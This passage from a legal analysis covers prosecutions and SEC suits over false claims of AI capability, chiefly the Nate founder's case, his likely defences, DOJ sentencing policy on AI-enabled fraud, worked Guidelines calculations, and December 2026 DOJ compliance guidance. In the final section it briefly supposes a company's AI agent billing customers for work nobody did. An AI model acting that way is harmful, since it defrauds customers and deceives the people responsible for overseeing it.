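Saniger, who was living in Barcelona, agreed to come to the United States without fighting extradition. He pleaded not guilty and is free on a $250,000 bond, Quinn Emanuel reported in June 2026. His pretrial motions were due in September, and a status conference was set for November 5, 2026. The SEC's suit has moved more slowly because the agency had to deliver the papers in Spain under an international treaty. The first conference in that suit was set for June 26. Neither side appears to have announced a plea deal or a trial date since.

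### The defences Saniger could raise

Quinn Emanuel describes Nate as the first case over AI disclosures to head for trial. The earlier settlements tested none of the likely defences.

Saniger could argue that some of his claims were puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. That might work for a phrase such as "intelligent automation", which appeared in Nate's pitch materials. Delphia could have made the same argument about its claim to spot companies "about to make it big", but it settled. The argument is much less likely to work for numbers. In February 2020 an investor asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He answered that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for the customers and sites Nate was targeting. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time.

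Saniger's lawyers may point out that he said he was describing "the automation piece only" and assuming a user base that represented the whole world. They could present the figures as an estimate of how well the technology would work, not as a count of orders. But the investor had asked about the failure rate "today", and an estimate would still have been misleading unless Saniger disclosed that the software did not yet work.

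Saniger also told investors that humans handled only "edge cases", the unusual orders that the AI could not complete. Almost every AI product needs some human help, so this would be a good defence if the software had handled most orders, but not if the automation rate was close to zero. The government's best-known evidence of the rate is a Slack message in which an employee told Saniger it was "essentially zero". But the message was sent on June 11, 2021, more than a year after the first investments and in the month the second round closed. The government will need the engineers' testimony or their earlier reports to show what Saniger knew before then.

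From autumn 2021, Nate did automate a significant share of orders with bots, which are simpler programs that work only on sites they have been set up for. This does little to help Saniger, because the investors had already paid by then. He had also told them in the first pitch that bots crash whenever a shop changes its site, so he will struggle to argue that he saw no difference between bots and AI.

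Finally, he could argue that the investors were professionals who checked the product themselves. An employee of one fund bought something through the app before the fund invested. But while investors suing for damages generally have to prove that they relied on a lie, the SEC and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone did. The checks may even help the government show that the claims mattered to investors, since people rarely ask about things they don't care about.

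The government also says that Saniger manipulated investors' checks on the company. He allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors, so that workers could complete those people's orders quickly. He also restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate, which he called a trade secret. If a jury believes this, his manipulation of the checks becomes evidence of intent. The defence would be stronger if his lawyers could show that a fund knew about the call centre and invested anyway.

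### SEC enforcement in 2026

The "back to basics" approach that David Woodcock described in May 2026 allows for AI cases, because a false claim about a product is disclosure fraud. In October he told Reuters that the SEC was examining what AI companies tell investors. "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information," he said, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Reuters cited investors' worries about an AI bubble and circular deals as context for the interview, but did not identify any company under review.

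The SEC has no rule specifically for AI disclosures. Its staff said in 2024 that companies need a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025, its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it. Neither statement binds companies.

On September 29, 2026, the SEC sued over a much cruder fraud, a fake trading platform called Cryptoaiml. Romero reported that the operators allegedly claimed their AI signals were 98% accurate, although no trading took place. They also filed a routine notice with the SEC that named an executive who does not seem to exist, then told investors that the SEC had certified the platform. The SEC did not name any individuals as defendants, and it traced about $12 million in crypto to accounts from which the money was then moved abroad, so victims may recover little even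 if the SEC wins.

The SEC's overall enforcement figures fell in fiscal 2025, as often happens when administrations change, according to *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure*. The more important change for AI washing is that the SEC appears to be moving away from negligence cases and towards intentional misconduct, so whether it is doing too little depends on which false claims one worries about. As The D&O Diary argued, the Nate suit shows little about the new leadership's priorities, because the investigation almost certainly began before the change of administration. The suit was still the newest SEC case over false AI claims in Quinn Emanuel's survey 14 months later, although that survey was not exhaustive.

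Only the SEC can bring a federal enforcement case against a listed company that carelessly overstates its AI to shareholders. If it drops negligence cases, those investors will have to sue for themselves and, under section 10(b), prove scienter. Defenders of the change can argue that a case like Presto's takes up staff time and ends without a fine, while investors lose far more to people who forge documents, but prosecutors can already pursue the forgers.

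## Justice Department policy on charging and sentencing AI fraud

Since 2024, Justice Department leaders have promised longer sentences for criminals who use AI. The policy was meant for AI-enabled fraud and probably does not apply to a founder who only pretended to have AI. Such a founder can still face many years in prison, because the federal Sentencing Guidelines set the range for fraud mainly by how much the victims lost.

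### What Monaco announced in 2024

Lisa Monaco, then the department's second-ranking official, announced the policy at Oxford University on February 14, 2024, in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*. She said American courts have long imposed longer sentences for crimes committed with guns because guns make those crimes more dangerous, and that AI "can also enhance the danger of a crime." Prosecutors would seek "stiffer sentences" where the misuse of AI had made an offence significantly more dangerous. If the existing sentencing enhancements, which raise the recommended prison range, proved inadequate, the department would ask for changes to them.

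On March 7, Monaco applied the policy to white-collar crime in a speech to the American Bar Association, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Keynote Remarks*. She said prosecutors would seek longer sentences for individuals and companies that deliberately misused AI to make a white-collar crime significantly more serious. "Fraud using AI is still fraud," she said. The law firm Mintz (2024) took her point to be that existing laws have no AI exemption.

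Monaco's examples involved people using AI that works. At Oxford she spoke of cloned voices that mislead voters and of amateur hackers who can now do more damage with AI. A founder who hires clerks to do the work of an AI product that doesn't exist has not misused AI.

A prosecutor could answer by extending Monaco's comparison of AI to a gun, since the Guidelines also lengthen a robber's sentence for pointing a toy gun at a cashier, though by less than for a real one. But the toy gun adds harm beyond the theft, because it terrifies the cashier and may get someone shot. Fake AI helps a founder raise money, and the Guidelines already count investors' losses.

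But a founder who forges bank statements with an image generator, or fakes a product demonstration with AI video, has misused AI even if the company's product contains none. Prosecutors would still have to show that AI made the fraud significantly more serious, which is doubtful if the founder could have made an equally convincing forgery with ordinary editing software.

Monaco also wanted prosecutors to consider AI when they assess a company's compliance program, its internal system for preventing and detecting crime. A good program can help a company avoid charges or get a lighter settlement. The Criminal Division published the resulting guidance on September 23, 2024, in the fifth version of its "Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs" (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024, *Key Insights from DOJ’s September 2024 Update*).

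Nicole Argentieri, then head of the division, said that prosecutors would ask whether a company had assessed the risks of the technology it uses and taken steps to reduce them. One risk she named was "false approvals and documentation generated by AI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*. For example, an employee might use AI to fake a manager's approval of a payment. These questions are a poor way to catch AI washing because they concern technology that a company actually has.

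### How a judge would apply the policy

Monaco's instruction binds prosecutors but not judges. A federal judge first uses the Guidelines to calculate a recommended range. That range has been advisory since a 2005 Supreme Court decision, so the judge then chooses a sentence that is, in the statute's words, "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to reflect the seriousness of the crime, deter others and serve the other purposes of punishment.

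In the first step, prosecutors can account for AI only through an existing enhancement. In a fraud case, they can argue that AI made the defendant's methods sophisticated, which adds two levels to the score that determines the range. They can also argue that the defendant used a special skill, which normally adds two more. The special-skill enhancement would fit an engineer who trained a voice-cloning model, but not someone who typed a request into a commercial app.

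If no enhancement fits, prosecutors can ask for a sentence at the top of the range or above it. In November 2025, the Sentencing Commission, the independent agency that writes the Guidelines, removed the list of approved reasons for departing from the range, so prosecutors now have to base this argument on the general purposes of sentencing in the statute. They generally have to prove only that the supporting facts are more likely than not true, which is the civil standard.

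### A fraud with a $40 million loss

Suppose a jury convicts a founder of one count of wire fraud for lying about AI, and the judge finds that investors lost $40 million and that the founder used sophisticated means. The loss thresholds come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which took effect on November 1, 2026.

| Step | Levels |
|---|---|
| Base level for fraud with a maximum sentence of at least 20 years | 7 |
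| Loss of more than $35 million but not more than $90 million | +22 |
| Sophisticated means | +2 |
| Total | 31 |

For a defendant with no criminal record, level 31 gives a sentencing range of 108 to 135 months. The loss accounts for 22 of the 31 levels. Without it, the founder's range would be 10 to 16 months.

The two-level increase for sophisticated means applies to especially complex or intricate ways of committing or hiding a fraud, whether or not the AI is real. A founder who rigs demonstrations and hides a dashboard from investors might well qualify, but a simple lie in a pitch deck probably would not. Without the increase, the range would be 87 to 108 months.

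Other facts can raise or lower the offense level. A timely guilty plea usually takes off three levels, which would reduce the range to 78 to 97 months. A first offender who did not cause any victim substantial financial hardship may get another two levels off, which is easier when the victims are venture funds than when they are retirees. An officer of a listed company who commits securities fraud gets four extra levels.

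The Commission raised the loss thresholds in 2026 to account for inflation, the first such change in more than a decade. The law firm Steptoe expects the new table to reduce the sentences defendants face in many financial cases. A $40 million loss adds 22 levels under both tables, but a $30 million loss adds 20 under the new table instead of 22, which lowers the bottom of the founder's range from 108 months to 87. Judges normally apply the Guidelines in force on the day of sentencing, so defendants can benefit even if they committed the fraud years earlier.

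The Sentencing Commission considered two larger changes, restructuring the loss table and eliminating the sophisticated-means enhancement, but adopted neither, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*.

### Why the money raised may not be the loss

The Sentencing Guidelines use the actual loss or the loss the defendant intended, whichever is greater. Actual loss means the financial harm the defendant could reasonably have foreseen, and judges generally subtract money the defendant returned before anyone discovered the fraud. A founder who raised $40 million through lies therefore did not necessarily cause a $40 million loss.

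The value of the investors' shares matters too. If the company owns useful software and the shares are still worth $10 million, the founder can argue for a loss of $30 million. With the same two levels for sophisticated means, these are the ranges for a first offender before any credit for a guilty plea:

| Loss to investors | Levels added for loss | Total | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 22 | 31 | 108–135 |
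| $30 million | 20 | 29 | 87–108 |
| $4 million | 16 | 25 | 57–71 |
| None | 0 | 12 | 10–16 |

The last row assumes that the founder did not intend a loss either. Its total is 12 because that is the minimum for a fraud with sophisticated means.

This limits the practical effect of *Kousisis*, the Supreme Court's 2025 wire fraud decision. A founder can no longer avoid conviction because his company prospered, but its success could spare him most of a ten-year sentence. Prosecutors might respond that he knew the product did not work and so intended investors to lose everything. He would say that he meant to use their money to build it. The outcome could depend on emails about the state of the software or what he planned to do with the money.

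The founder of a failed company has a harder argument to make, that it would have collapsed anyway, perhaps because the whole market fell. Prosecutors can reply that investors would never have been exposed to the market if the founder had told the truth, and that a company selling software it does not have is likely to fail.

Nate's investors put in more than $40 million and lost nearly all of it, so the loss may be close to the amount raised. Paul Roberts of Kubient was sentenced to a year and a day, although his company raised about $33 million. If the judge had counted all of that as loss and followed the Guidelines, the sentence would probably have been more than five years, even with credit for his plea. The Guidelines calculation is therefore a poor predictor of any one sentence, but it shows what prosecutors and defense lawyers will dispute.

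### The proposed AI enhancement

Following up on Monaco's promise to seek changes, the Department of Justice (2024) sent the Sentencing Commission a letter on July 15, 2024, asking it to consider an enhancement for any defendant who used AI to prepare a crime, commit it or avoid being caught. The department did not say how many levels the enhancement should add. A two-level increase, which is common, would raise the sentencing range for a $40 million fraud to 135 to 168 months.

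The Commission has not adopted the proposal, so judges have no such enhancement to apply. According to Resch, in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, it voted for seven amendments on April 16, 2026, covering matters such as drugs, inflation and sentencing for multiple counts. None creates an AI enhancement.

A judge could still impose a longer sentence because a defendant used AI, but clear examples are hard to find. The Department of Justice's *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, a summary of its work from 2021 to 2025, mentions the instruction to prosecutors and the request to the Commission, but gives no example of a court lengthening a sentence for this reason.

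Lawyers had doubted from the start that the policy would change much. An article on the legal site JD Supra objected that Monaco had given little guidance on how it would work in practice and that courts might not agree with it. The law firm Willkie said it was unclear whether her remarks would change the department's charging or sentencing practices. Laurie Levenson, a law professor, defended the speech in the Daily Journal, saying that the threats to elections and cybersecurity were "real and substantial" and that Monaco wanted to show the department was taking them seriously. Those are good reasons for the speech, but they leave open what sentences prosecutors should request.

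Another objection is that the Guidelines already increase sentences for the harm AI does. If cloned voices help a fraudster defraud more people, the loss rises and so does the sentencing range. If the technique is elaborate, the enhancement for sophisticated means applies. The department answered in its letter that an AI enhancement would cover every kind of crime and would apply even if the defendant used AI in an unsophisticated way. This is persuasive for crimes such as election interference, which may cause no financial loss, but less so for fraud.

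The enhancement proposed in the letter was also much broader than what Monaco had called for in her speeches. She wanted longer sentences where AI made a crime significantly more dangerous or serious, while the enhancement would have applied to any use of AI. A founder who asked a chatbot to polish false claims about AI could have received a longer sentence than one who wrote the same claims without help. Because so many people now write with AI, the enhancement might have applied to most fraud.

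### Enforcement under the Trump administration

The department has archived both of Monaco's speeches on its website. It does not appear to have formally withdrawn her instruction on sentencing, but in recent announcements it has emphasized investigating and prosecuting the misuse of AI more than seeking longer sentences.

Those announcements call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, as federal agencies have been instructed to do since September 2026. The term covers AI in general, including ordinary chatbots and voice-cloning tools.

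On November 5, 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment over an alleged impersonation scheme. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit used AI to defraud companies around the world of $129 million. Authorities arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom between June and September, and the United States has asked for their extradition.

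Monaco's policy fits this case well, since the defendants allegedly used AI to deceive their victims. Yet the AI might add nothing to their range under the Guidelines. On a wire fraud conviction, a loss of $129 million would add 24 levels to the base of 7. The enhancement for sophisticated means would add two more, but so would running much of the scheme from abroad, and a judge can't count both. Either way the total would be 33, for a range of 135 to 168 months before other adjustments. To get a longer sentence because of the AI, prosecutors would have to persuade the judge that the loss figure didn't reflect how dangerous using AI this way was.

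At about the same time, the department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to a similar group at the White House (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its job includes ensuring that AI is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). This again describes people misusing AI, but the task force could also help to coordinate cases over false claims about AI, because it covers civil as well as criminal enforcement.

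The department had already created a National Fraud Enforcement Division in April 2026. A policy memo tells its prosecutors to follow the department's general policies when they investigate companies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. They should therefore apply the department's newest guidance on AI.

### The guidance of December 2026

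Attorney General Todd Blanche issued that guidance on December 3, 2026, in a nine-page memorandum on how prosecutors should judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. The guidance creates no new legal obligations, and the department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

Under the guidance, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness, which means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirming it. If a company's AI agent started billing customers for work that nobody did, the first false invoices would not make the company criminally liable. But prosecutors could have a case if managers received complaints and told staff not to look into them because revenue was rising.

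The same doctrine can apply to some founders who never check their own claims. A founder who suspects that clerks are doing the work, and avoids reading the logs so that he can keep telling investors otherwise, faces much greater legal risk than one who simply trusts his engineer.

Companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorized to do, how they track its risks and how managers learn of incidents. Restricting an AI agent's permissions and instructing it to "follow the law" is not enough. But a company can get credit for a sensible compliance program that failed to prevent a crime, especially if it detected the problem early enough to fix and report it. In the Department of Justice's (2026) announcement, task force co-chair Stephen Weiss urged companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing.

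Prosecutors will also ask whether a company's records can reliably show what its AI did and what people told it to do. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) highlights zero data retention, under which an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Companies often choose it to protect confidential information. A company that uses it may have to justify the choice to prosecutors, although the guidance does not forbid it or require any particular method of keeping records.

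Neither the department's announcement nor Smalley's account mentions false claims about AI. The guidance is about companies, but the defendants in the Joonko, Kubient and Nate prosecutions are individuals, and a compliance program offers little protection when the person accused of lying runs the company.

The advice on records could still matter in AI-washing cases. Logs that separate the work of software from the work of people would show whether an app's software completed 95% of its orders or almost none. A company could use these logs to defend true claims, and prosecutors could use them to prove that a founder knew a claim was false.
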